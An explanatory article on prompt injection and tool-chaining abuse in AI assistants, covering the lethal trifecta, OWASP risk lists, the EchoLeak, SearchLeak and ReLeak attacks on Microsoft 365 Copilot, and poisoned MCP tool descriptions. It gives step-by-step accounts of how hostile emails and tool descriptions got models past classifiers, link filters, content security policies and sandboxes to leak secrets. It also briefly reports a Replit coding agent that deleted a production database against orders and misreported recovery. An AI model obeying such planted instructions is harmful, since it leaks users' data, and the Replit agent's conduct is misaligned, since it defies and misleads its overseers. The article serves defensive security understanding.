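# Prompt injection and tool-chaining abuse in AI-native applications: attacks, gaps in visibility and protections

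## How AI applications read text, choose tools and can be misled

An AI-native application is software built around a large language model that interprets requests and decides what the program does next. In an ordinary mail program, clicking the search button runs a search because a programmer linked the two. In an AI-native mail assistant, a user might type "find out what we agreed with the printers and tell Anna", and the model then decides to search the mailbox, read what it finds and send Anna a message, a sequence no programmer set in advance. Companies now sell such assistants for office work, programming, web browsing and customer service.

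Taking instructions in ordinary language makes a model flexible but also vulnerable, because it reads a lot of ordinary language that other people wrote. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. A successful injection makes a plain chatbot give a bad answer, but if the application can search mail, share files, run code or make payments, the attacker can use those functions too.

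### The agent loop

Most of these applications run the model as an agent, in a loop where the model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. In an invented example, Mara buys timber for a furniture maker and has an assistant with tools to search her mailbox, create documents and share them by link. She asks it for a briefing before tomorrow's meeting with Northfield, a supplier.

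The program first assembles a text that starts with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of each tool and its arguments, followed by Mara's request. It splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model as a single sequence. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, and the program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Here the new tokens form a tool call, a structured request such as `search_mail(query="Northfield")`. The model has no access to the mailbox. The program recognises the tool call's format, runs the search under Mara's login and appends the fourteen messages it finds to the sequence. The model then runs over the longer sequence and produces either another tool call or the finished answer.

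The sequence now contains text from the developer, Mara, her colleagues and anyone who knows her email address. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) traces the whole problem to combining text from different sources in this way. A model follows instructions in the text it receives, and it cannot reliably rank them by source.

Applications mark where the system prompt stops and where a tool result starts, and model developers train their models to give the application developer's text priority. This helps, but the model also relies on other cues. Researchers quoted on Willison's weblog took attack text written in the style that usually goes with a particular label and reworded it slightly to look less like that style, without changing its meaning to a human reader. Average attack success in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%. So the model was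 judging the source of the text partly by its style, which an attacker controls.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The first widely noticed demonstrations came in September 2022, when Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was itself an instruction to ignore the translation task and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model. A day after the first examples, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and argued that this was a security flaw, since developers were already building products by joining users' text to their own prompts. A Twitter user had used the phrase that May, and the security company Preamble had also found the flaw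 by then. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), it reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May and went public on 22 September.

These were direct injections, in which the attacker types the hostile text into the application. That same month, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work, and strangers soon got it to post its own instructions and threats against the president.

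Indirect prompt injection places hostile text in content that the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a tool result. The attacker never interacts with the application directly, and the victim is the person using it. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of these attacks and tested them on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Bing Chat could read the open page from a sidebar in the Edge browser, and instructions on that page that were invisible to the user changed how it behaved. The team also described how an attacker can deliver the instructions by publishing a page and waiting for a search to retrieve it, sending an email, persuading a user to paste in text, or planting a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

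Two of their observations still hold. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code, because the text could control whether and how the application called other services. They also noticed that an attacker often had to supply only a goal, and the model filled in the steps. Their demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible, but they did not measure how often the attacks would work.

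*APEX* (2026) adds two newer carriers of injected instructions. The first is servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call tools. The second is "skills", which are packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. *APEX* also points out that an agent's legitimate work often depends on untrusted text, as when it summarises a web page, so an application cannot simply discard everything that comes from outside.

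Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, though people often use the words interchangeably, as Willison (2024) complained. A jailbreak gets a model past the safety rules its maker trained into it, for example to obtain a recipe for napalm. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. The blog note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* records Willison's test that an attack is prompt injection only if such joining takes place. A developer who thinks prompt injection means coaxing rude or dangerous answers out of a chatbot will treat it as the model vendor's problem and do nothing about the mail assistant. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard references file jailbreaking under prompt injection. These are the 2025 risk list for language models from the security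 non-profit OWASP and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI. Buyers therefore can't assume which attack a product covers when it promises "prompt injection protection", as it may cover either or both. Pillar sells AI security products, but anyone can check the classifications.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, a flaw that web developers have known about for nearly thirty years. Programs use SQL to query databases. A vulnerable website builds a query by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor types into a form, so a visitor who types the right punctuation can end the intended query early and add another command, such as one that deletes a table. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a query containing a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately, and the database engine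 treats that text as a value, whatever it contains.

In 2022 Willison hoped that model makers might offer one channel for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already had a model with separate fields for the two, but it still followed commands in the data field. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that separating them was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

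The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) adopted that doubt as its position in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that the common comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it implies that prompt injection can be fixed in the same way. SQL injection and similar flaws, such as buffer overflows, occur when a system that handles data and instructions differently confuses the two, and a good fix restores the separation. A language model has no such separation to restore, because it only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, training the model to prefer its developer's instructions and marking which text is data are all attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection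 can be, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

This argument shows that the model alone cannot provide a guarantee against prompt injection, at least as developers build models now. It does not show how large the remaining risk has to be, and training could in principle make failures rare. But an attacker can search for those rare failures by trying repeatedly, with endless ways to phrase an attack. Willison considers stopping 95% of attempts a failing grade by the standards of web security. The argument applies only to the model, so ordinary code elsewhere in the application can still refuse to carry out a tool call. David C wants designers to put most of their effort into that code.

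### Three permitted calls that leak a secret

Mara's briefing shows why refusing a call is harder than it sounds. The search returned fourteen messages, including an internal email that states the highest price her company will pay Northfield. Another message, from an outsider who knows about the meeting, looks like a note on logistics but contains instructions for any assistant that reads it to include the internal pricing discussion in the briefing and share the result with a certain address. The model follows these instructions. Suppose the company checks every tool call against Mara's permissions before it runs.

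| Tool call | What the check asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search mail for "Northfield" | May Mara read her own mailbox? | Pass |
| Create a document | May Mara write up her own mail? | Pass |
| Share the document by link | May Mara share her documents with business contacts outside the company? | Pass |

All the answers are correct, yet a stranger now has the company's negotiating limit. The harm came from moving text from a confidential message into a new document and then sharing it through a link, and no single check covers that whole path. A scanner that blocks files labelled confidential might also miss the leak, because the model rewrote the figure into a document that never had a label. The company could forbid all sharing with outsiders, but Mara's job is to deal with suppliers, who are outsiders.

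This is tool-chaining abuse, which steers an application into a sequence of tool calls that are each permitted alone but do harm together. *AgentLAB* (2026), a set of tests for attacks that unfold over many steps, adds that the agent would reject the same task if asked outright. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) lists routes for this abuse, including one in which text returned by one tool becomes an argument for the next without validation. In Mara's case, the outsider's address passed from the mail search into the sharing call this way.

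*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), from Amazon's AWS AI Labs and the University of California, Berkeley, provides the best measurement of how agents handle such sequences. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to compress an important document to save space, then delete the now redundant original, then clear out old ZIP files. Each request is normal on its own, but together they destroy the only copy of the document.

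The team used models to build such chains automatically. One model planned two to six tool calls, of which only the last did damage. Another ran each call in a simulated setting, such as a workplace or bank, to confirm that it worked. A third wrote innocent-sounding requests leading up to the final step. An attacking model then had up to three turns to get a live agent to take that step. Across 483 cases and eight agents, it succeeded 91.2% of the time on average.

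That figure measures how badly agents judge a sequence of steps that somebody has set up well. The attacker in *STAC* typed directly into the agent, knew which tools and data it had, and supplied a fabricated history in which the agent had already cooperated with the earlier steps. Success rates were substantially lower when Li and colleagues withheld the inside knowledge, so Mara's outsider would have a harder time. They did not test instructions planted in emails or web pages.

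### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Mara's assistant acted as what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The outsider could not open Mara's mailbox, but the assistant opened it for her and then used what it found on the outsider's behalf. In conventional software, developers fix this by making the program check the rights of whoever is behind each request, which works only if the program can identify that person. Once the fourteen messages have joined the sequence, Mara's assistant cannot reliably tell her wishes from the outsider's. David C therefore calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker who can reach the model can also use its tools.

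He likes a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from a party, the model's privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, Mara's assistant would lose the right to share her documents as soon as it opened the outsider's email. The same would happen on most working days, since nearly everyone's mailbox contains mail from strangers.

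Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quicker way to spot the danger. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and some way to send data out. Mara's assistant has all of these, and the mailbox alone supplies the first two. Ways out are easy to overlook, because any tool that can load an image from the web or show the user a clickable link can carry stolen text in the address it requests. By June 2025 Willison could list attacks of this kind on more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT to Slack. The vendors had fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the way out, since they could not stop the model from obeying. A vendor can only do that for its own product, though. MCP encourages users to combine tools from many sources, and a user can assemble the trifecta from parts that are each harmless. (Meta has since turned the idea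 into a design budget, its "Rule of Two", under which an agent working without human approval may have any two of the properties.)

The trifecta covers only data theft. The attack in *STAC* that made a document disappear didn't need a way to send data out, and an agent that can delete files or send payments is dangerous even without one.

### What a blind spot is

Suppose Mara's company investigates a month later. The document system recorded that Mara's account created a sharing link at 10:42, which looks like dozens of others she has created. The mail system recorded that her assistant searched her mailbox, as it does every day. When the task ended, the application may have discarded the sequence of tokens that contained the outsider's instructions and the model's output after reading them.

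A blind spot here is an action that the system authorised and that its monitoring either logged as normal or did not log. Missing records can be addressed by collecting more. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. He adds that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so failed calls may give early warning. Records that look normal are the harder problem because every entry is accurate, and somebody has to connect the email, the document and the link before anything seems wrong.

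### Where injection sits in the OWASP risk lists

Many companies decide what to defend against by consulting OWASP's ranked lists of software risks, two of which are now relevant here. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reported that prompt injection remains first in the 2026 list for language-model applications, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", the risk from giving a model more power to act than its job needs.

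The second list, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, is specific to agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced it in December 2025 and linked most of the categories to a known incident or demonstration.

| Category | What goes wrong | OWASP's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden prompts redirect the agent | EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot |
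| 2. Tool misuse | The agent puts a legitimate tool to destructive use | Amazon Q |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials extend the agent's reach | None given |
| 4. Agentic supply chain | Attackers poison components the agent loads as it runs | GitHub's MCP server |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Plain-language input ends in running hostile code | AutoGPT |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Planted text alters behaviour long afterwards | Gemini's memory |
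| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None given |
| 8. Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | None given |
| 9. Exploitation of human trust | Polished explanations win approval for harmful actions | None given |
| 10. Rogue agents | The agent acts against its instructions with no attacker | Replit |

In June 2026 OWASP followed the list with a longer study, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. It maps prompt injection to six of the list's ten categories, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. OWASP thus treats injection as a common cause of several kinds of failure, of which goal hijack is only the most obvious. The 2026 edition ties nearly every category to published vulnerabilities, vendors' advisories or breach reports,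 whereas the 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats.

Injection did not cause everything on the list. In the Replit case of 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing, invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. No attacker took part, but as Help Net Security notes, an attacker would use the same permissions through an injected prompt, so limiting them deals with both accidents and attacks.

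Prompt injection's first place on the risk list rests partly on expert judgement, which rates the threat higher than recorded incidents do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported in August 2026 that practitioners' perception of the threat closely matches the evidence from real incidents for disclosure of sensitive information, but not for prompt injection. Attackers may still find stolen passwords easier, or successful injections may look like Mara's sharing link and go uncounted. We can't infer which explanation is right from the number of reported incidents.

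## EchoLeak and ReLeak: emails that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

EchoLeak, OWASP's example of goal hijack, was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found it in January 2025 and published it on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it. Cato Networks bought Aim that September. On 3 December 2026 the same team, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. Both EchoLeak and ReLeak were demonstrations, and nobody has reported their use against a customer. They show in unusual detail how one email could get past several safeguards. Comparing them also shows what Microsoft repaired and what still worked eighteen months later.

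EchoLeak and ReLeak are zero-click attacks, meaning the victim doesn't need to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. The victim does have to use Copilot, because the hostile email sits in the mailbox until an ordinary question makes Copilot retrieve it.

### How an outsider's email reached the model

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches that person's mailbox, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, and gives the model the passages that seem relevant along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Anyone who knows an employee's email address can add text to the mailbox Copilot searches, even though only employees can ask it questions.

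The attacker must first get the email retrieved without knowing what the employee will ask. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of how they did this. Many RAG systems convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space where passages with similar meanings lie close together. The system converts the question in the same way and retrieves the nearest passages. A short email about one subject has one position, so only questions near that subject will retrieve it. Ravia's solution, "RAG spraying", occupies many positions at once with either a batch of emails or one long email that the system cuts into chunks.

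The team looked for a way to scatter copies of the same instructions across the embedding space. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, adding random characters and swapping letters for lookalikes lowered the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7. That was lower than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science", although a language model could probably still read the altered text. But the team did not know which embedding model Copilot used, or whether Copilot used one at all, so they could not work out where in the space the copies would be.

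The email was a long series of guides to things employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave of absence, with the same instructions under every heading. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no retrieval rate, so we don't know how long a real attacker would have had to wait for Copilot to retrieve the email.

### Four safeguards and how the email passed them

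Microsoft's XPIA ("cross-prompt injection attack") classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, was supposed to catch injected instructions before they reached Copilot's main model. Aim's email got through because its instructions read like requests to the employee who received it, and it never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot. Such an email is hard to distinguish from genuine business email, which often tells people to do things. Ravia adds that there are few good collections of real injections from which a classifier could learn the difference.

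The attacker also needed a way to get the data out. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study that takes the steps of the attack from Aim's account, points out that Copilot could not send email on its own. But it could write links, and a web server logs the whole address a browser requests, including any text added to it. The attacker therefore instructed Copilot to pick the most sensitive item in the conversation and write it into an address on the attacker's server.

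Microsoft had a filter that was supposed to remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. A Markdown link can have its address right beside the clickable words, or it can use a label whose address appears elsewhere in the text. The filter caught only the first form.

At this point Aim's attack still required the user to click a link. Replacing the link with an image removed that step, because browsers fetch images automatically when they display a page. Markdown images can use the same labels as links, and the filter missed those too.

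The browser still blocked the request because of Copilot's content security policy. A website sends this policy to the browser to list the sources from which a page may load images, scripts and other material. Copilot's list of permitted image sources had some forty entries, nearly all of them Microsoft's own services, and did not include the attacker's server. So the team searched the list for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. It found one in SharePoint that worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and then one in Teams with no such condition. The browser requested the "image" from Teams, a Teams server fetched the attacker's address, and the secret appeared in the attacker's log. The policy did not prevent this because it restricts only what the browser requests, not what an approved server requests next.

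The last safeguard was Copilot's list of sources, which would have pointed the victim to a strange email. But the email included an instruction never to refer to it, citing compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would at most have seen what looked like a broken image.

The leak could include anything in the conversation at that moment: earlier questions and answers, the documents Copilot had just fetched, and the names of the user and the company. It could not include the whole mailbox. The hostile email and something worth stealing had to end up in the same conversation, but the attacker did not need to know what the secret was, because the model selected what to leak.

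Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. This is a confused deputy problem, but Ravia argues that a new name is useful. Once programmers distinguished stack overflows from other buffer overflows, they could build a specific defence against them, and Ravia hopes for a similar defence that stops outside emails from reaching internal data. Aim was selling a guardrail built on that idea, so it had a commercial reason to present the flaw as a new class. On the day of the disclosure, Willison (2025) described the flaw in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* as an extended variant of a leak already familiar from a dozen products. Willison is right about the pattern, but Aim added a complete attack that got through four working safeguards in a product large companies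 relied on, without the user clicking anything.

### Why EchoLeak has two severity scores

Under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5 (high). The entry in GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, lists the inputs behind both scores.

Microsoft and the NVD agreed on most of them. The attack works over a network, is not complex, needs no privileges and no action by the victim, and causes a high loss of confidentiality. They disagreed on two points:

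| Input | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: does the harm reach beyond the flawed component into something under separate security control? | Changed | Unchanged |
| Integrity: can the attacker alter data? | Low | None |
| Resulting exploitability | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Resulting impact | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Final score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

The standard adds exploitability to impact, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the scope changed, and rounds up to one decimal place. The NVD's score is therefore 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5, and Microsoft's is 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7), or 9.3. Changing only the scope setting would have raised the NVD's score to 8.6, so that setting accounts for most of the gap.

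Either scope setting is defensible. The scope is unchanged if Copilot, the mailbox and SharePoint count as one Microsoft service, and changed if Copilot counts as a separate component that reads the mailbox with the user's permission. CVSS works best for software with clear boundaries, and an assistant that reads from everything around it has few. Microsoft may have rated the integrity impact "low" because the attacker could influence the answer the victim saw, but the entry gives no reasons. The difference between 7.5 and 9.3 would normally matter to a company that ranks its repairs by score, but here customers had nothing to install because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

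### The repair took almost five months

Aim reported EchoLeak in January 2025. Kundu reports in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* that Microsoft had a first fix ready by April but delayed it after its engineers found further flaws in May. Kundu also reports that Microsoft first tried to block the attack's paths through the affected applications, but failed because the model behaved unpredictably and offered so many paths. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said the delay was on the "very high side of something like this". Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May and the public advisory to 11 June.

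They also describe how Microsoft began stripping label-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. Stripping links and images closes one route for leaking data. Keeping outside messages away from the model protects more generally, since the model can't follow instructions it never receives, but it also removes useful material.

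Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. On 14 June 2025, three days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of attackers' text being "weaponized" to cause concrete data theft in a production system, but it was researchers who caused the leak.

### Approved services as carriers: CamoLeak and SearchLeak

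EchoLeak depended on an approved server that fetched any address it received. Closing that route in Teams did not fix similar services elsewhere, and researchers soon found two more in Microsoft products.

*GitHub Copilot Flaw Allowed Silent Data Theft* (Underhill, 2025) describes CamoLeak, an attack by the researcher Omer Mayraz on GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant on the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns. The attack began with an invisible comment in a proposed code change. GitHub's protection was stronger than a list of approved domains. It passed all outside images through its own server, Camo, which fetched an address only if it carried GitHub's cryptographic signature. Copilot could not forge a signature, so it could not create a new address containing a secret. Mayraz instead collected signed addresses in advance, one for each character, all leading to invisible one-pixel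 images on a server Mayraz controlled. Copilot then listed the images in an order that spelled out the stolen text, so the sequence of requests revealed it even though no single address contained it. GitHub has fixed the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.6.

The other attack came in June 2026, about halfway between GitHub's case and ReLeak. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack chain in Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search. Varonis sells data-security software, but its explanation is specific enough to follow each step.

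Unlike EchoLeak, which started with an email, SearchLeak started when the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions to carry out. Because the link led to Microsoft, ordinary link filters were unlikely to block it. Varonis had used the same technique on the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack it called Reprompt, and was surprised that it also worked on the business version.

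The instructions told Copilot to search the victim's email and put a message's subject line into the address of an image. Many services put login codes in subject lines. A Microsoft safeguard marked Copilot's output as code so that the browser would show any image instruction as plain text. But Copilot displays an answer while the model is still writing it, and the safeguard acted only on the finished answer. By then the browser had already requested the image. This is called a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

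The content security policy was again an obstacle, and this time the researchers bypassed it through Bing. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at an address the user supplies, and its servers fetch that picture to do so. Because Bing was on the policy's approved list, the browser made the request, and Bing's servers then sent the stolen title to the attacker. Bing was already on the list when Ravia published it a year earlier.

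Microsoft patched SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) on the Tuesday before Varonis published, according to SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*. Its severity is as confusing as EchoLeak's. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists a score of 7.5 alongside Microsoft's separate "critical" label, and marks the flaw as not exploited. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* turned the label into "10/10". The 7.5 assumes that the victim doesn't have to do anything. Counting the click that Varonis needed would lower it to 6.5.

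### ReLeak: an image, a file and a sandbox

Varonis advised companies to treat any approved domain that fetches URLs for its users as a possible route for data leaks. Microsoft received three more reports within about ten weeks. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, presents Cato's findings, and the attack was again zero-click. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Cato had AI agents write hostile prompts and test them against Copilot. Attackers can also use this kind of automation to keep rewording an attack with little effort until something works.

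All three chains begin with an email that Copilot retrieves during a normal request and that the XPIA protections failed to stop. They differ in how the data leaves.

In the image chain (CVE-2026-124115), Copilot put confidential information into an image address, and Bing sent that information to the attacker's server when it fetched the address. This closely resembles the second half of SearchLeak. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, so attackers could still use Bing to extract data at least seven weeks after Microsoft had patched SearchLeak. Microsoft may have fixed one Bing function but not another, or it may have fixed only the earlier steps of the SearchLeak chain. Microsoft's public record for the image chain was still empty in early December.

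The file chain (CVE-2026-124132) did not need a browser. The instructions had Copilot create a document with a link that contained the stolen data. Once the file was in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's background services processed it and visited the link. Cato reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, an article on the Russian news site Pravda.ru, reports that the requests arrived one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, although the user never opened the file. A content security policy would not block the request because it does not come from a web page. Monitoring on the employee's computer would also miss it because it comes from Microsoft's servers. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, the request similarly came from the provider's servers.

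The third chain (CVE-2026-78501) used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs that the model writes, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and Microsoft's documentation incorrectly stated that this one blocked outgoing network traffic. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that settings inside the sandbox directed programs to connect through an intermediary server. Cato told Copilot to remove the settings, and the program then connected directly to the internet. On this account, the isolation depended on settings that the programs could delete, and a barrier outside the sandbox would have blocked the connection regardless of what the program did.

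Other sandboxes for AI-written code have leaked in different ways. The security company BeyondTrust found that Amazon's code interpreter for agents still allowed DNS queries in a mode described as having no network access. DNS translates website names into numerical addresses, and a query about a name the attacker controls reaches the attacker's server, so the name itself can carry data. BeyondTrust told Amazon in September 2025, and Amazon replied that the behaviour was intended and that customers wanting full isolation should choose another mode, according to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026). Microsoft's own sandbox had also failed before, in an attack called ChatMate that the security company Rubrik reported in February 2026, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*. A buyer who reads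 "no network access" in a product description should probably ask who has tested that claim.

### Why a business requirement worked where an order did not

Copilot refused Cato's instruction when the email stated it outright, but followed it when the email presented it as a routine business requirement needed to complete the user's task. In the passage TechRadar quotes, Cato calls this disguise the key to the attack and says Copilot then treated the retrieved text "as authority over its actions". Copilot did not ask the user before sending anything.

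Cato's observation does not show what happened inside the model, but a plausible explanation is that a requirement can seem like part of the user's request. If someone asks for a summary and a retrieved message says that summaries must include a certain reference, including it looks like doing the task properly. An order to find secrets and send them somewhere, by contrast, is unrelated to the request and resembles the attacks that developers train models to refuse.

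Offices have many genuine rules like this, such as requiring an invoice to quote the order number or a contract to use the approved template. Developers can't simply train an assistant to ignore every requirement it finds in a document, because it would then do its work badly. A genuine rule differs from a planted one in who wrote it and whether that person had the right to set rules, and a model that judges text partly by its style is poorly equipped to tell them apart.

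EchoLeak's instructions were similarly disguised, as if written to a human reader. Aim needed the disguise to get past the classifier. By ReLeak, it also had to get past the model's refusal of direct orders. That could be a sign of improvement, but Aim did not report trying a direct order on the 2025 model, so there is no baseline for comparison.

Refusals can also help an attacker. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that Varonis reported to Microsoft in December 2025. The researchers kept asking Copilot why it had declined, and each explanation revealed a little more about its safeguards, until they knew enough to get round them.

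### What Microsoft repaired and what stayed the same

| Attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot | How the instructions arrived | How the data left | Date of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Image address fetched through Teams | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link that the victim clicked | Image address fetched through Bing | June 2026 |
| ReLeak, image chain | Email | Image address fetched through Bing | 15 November 2026 |
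| ReLeak, file chain | Email | Link in a new file, fetched by background services | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, sandbox chain | Email | Direct connection from Python code | 17 September 2026 |

Microsoft fixed all of these flaws before the researchers published. It was faster the second time, repairing the sandbox flaw four to seven weeks after Cato's report, depending on when in the reporting period Cato sent it. The other two repairs took roughly twelve to sixteen weeks. Microsoft rated the sandbox flaw 8.6. The identification numbers for the image and file chains were still "reserved" when Infosecurity Magazine wrote about them, so outsiders could not look up their scores or technical details.

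Cato said it was not aware of any customers affected by ReLeak. That is weaker evidence than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak, because Cato, unlike Microsoft, can't inspect the records of Microsoft's service. Still, no source describes a real attack through any of the five routes in the table.

Infosecurity Magazine quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI applications and has an interest in that conclusion. Its standard is also hard to meet if progress means that an email can no longer influence the model at all. If David C is right, no developer of such assistants can guarantee that with current models, so Microsoft is hardly the only one to blame.

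The verdict is fairer for the routes by which data leaves Copilot, because they are ordinary software that Microsoft controls. Microsoft knew from EchoLeak that an approved server could fetch an attacker's address, yet Bing still did so in the summer of 2026, even after SearchLeak. The sandbox flaw was a conventional mistake too, and Microsoft could have found it by testing the claim in its own documentation. Copilot's abilities to write files and run code each gave the same kind of email another route. Microsoft has fixed individual routes promptly enough, but the record suggests that it was not checking all of them for the same fault, or not checking new ones before releasing them.

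## Poisoned tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol

The tools that leaked data in the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot all belonged to Microsoft. Many companies also connect their assistants to tools that outsiders write and run, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each tool comes with a description that the model reads, and whoever writes the description can put instructions in it.

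Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024. TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* reports that Anthropic donated the standard in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Before MCP, developers had to write custom code to connect an AI application to each outside service. Now a company can publish one MCP server, a program that offers tools, and any application with an MCP client can use it.

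### How a server's text reaches the model

The client asks the server for a list of its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema. The schema lists the tool's arguments and their types, and can describe each argument in words. The application adds this text to what the model reads. When the model calls a tool, the client passes the call to the server, which runs its own code and returns the result.

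The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives the example of a tool called `get_weather`, with a one-line description and a single argument for a city name or zip code. The model needs this text to decide when to call the tool and what to send it. But a description can contain anything, including text about private files or other tools. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) examined twelve widely used frameworks for building agents and found that every one passed the server's text to the model without validating it.

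An early version of the specification, from March 2025 and copied at Glama (2025), tells developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and to get the user's consent before any tool call. The July 2026 version repeats the warning for "annotations", which are optional notes on how a tool behaves. A developer can follow that rule by not relying on a server's assurance that a tool is harmless. But the application still has to give the model the description, because the model needs it to identify what the tool is for.

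### Poisoning, shadowing and changes after approval

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) named three ways to abuse this arrangement. Invariant was selling a security product for agents, but it published enough detail for others to repeat its tests.

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description. Invariant built a tool that added two numbers and took a note as an extra argument. The tool's description told the model to fill the note with the contents of private files. Cursor, a programming assistant, read the user's configuration file and SSH key (a secret used to log in to other computers) and sent both to the server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the confirmation box did not show the key even when expanded.

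Shadowing means using one tool's description to change how the model uses a different tool. Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a hostile one that offered an addition tool. That tool's description contained a false rule about email, and Cursor then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient.

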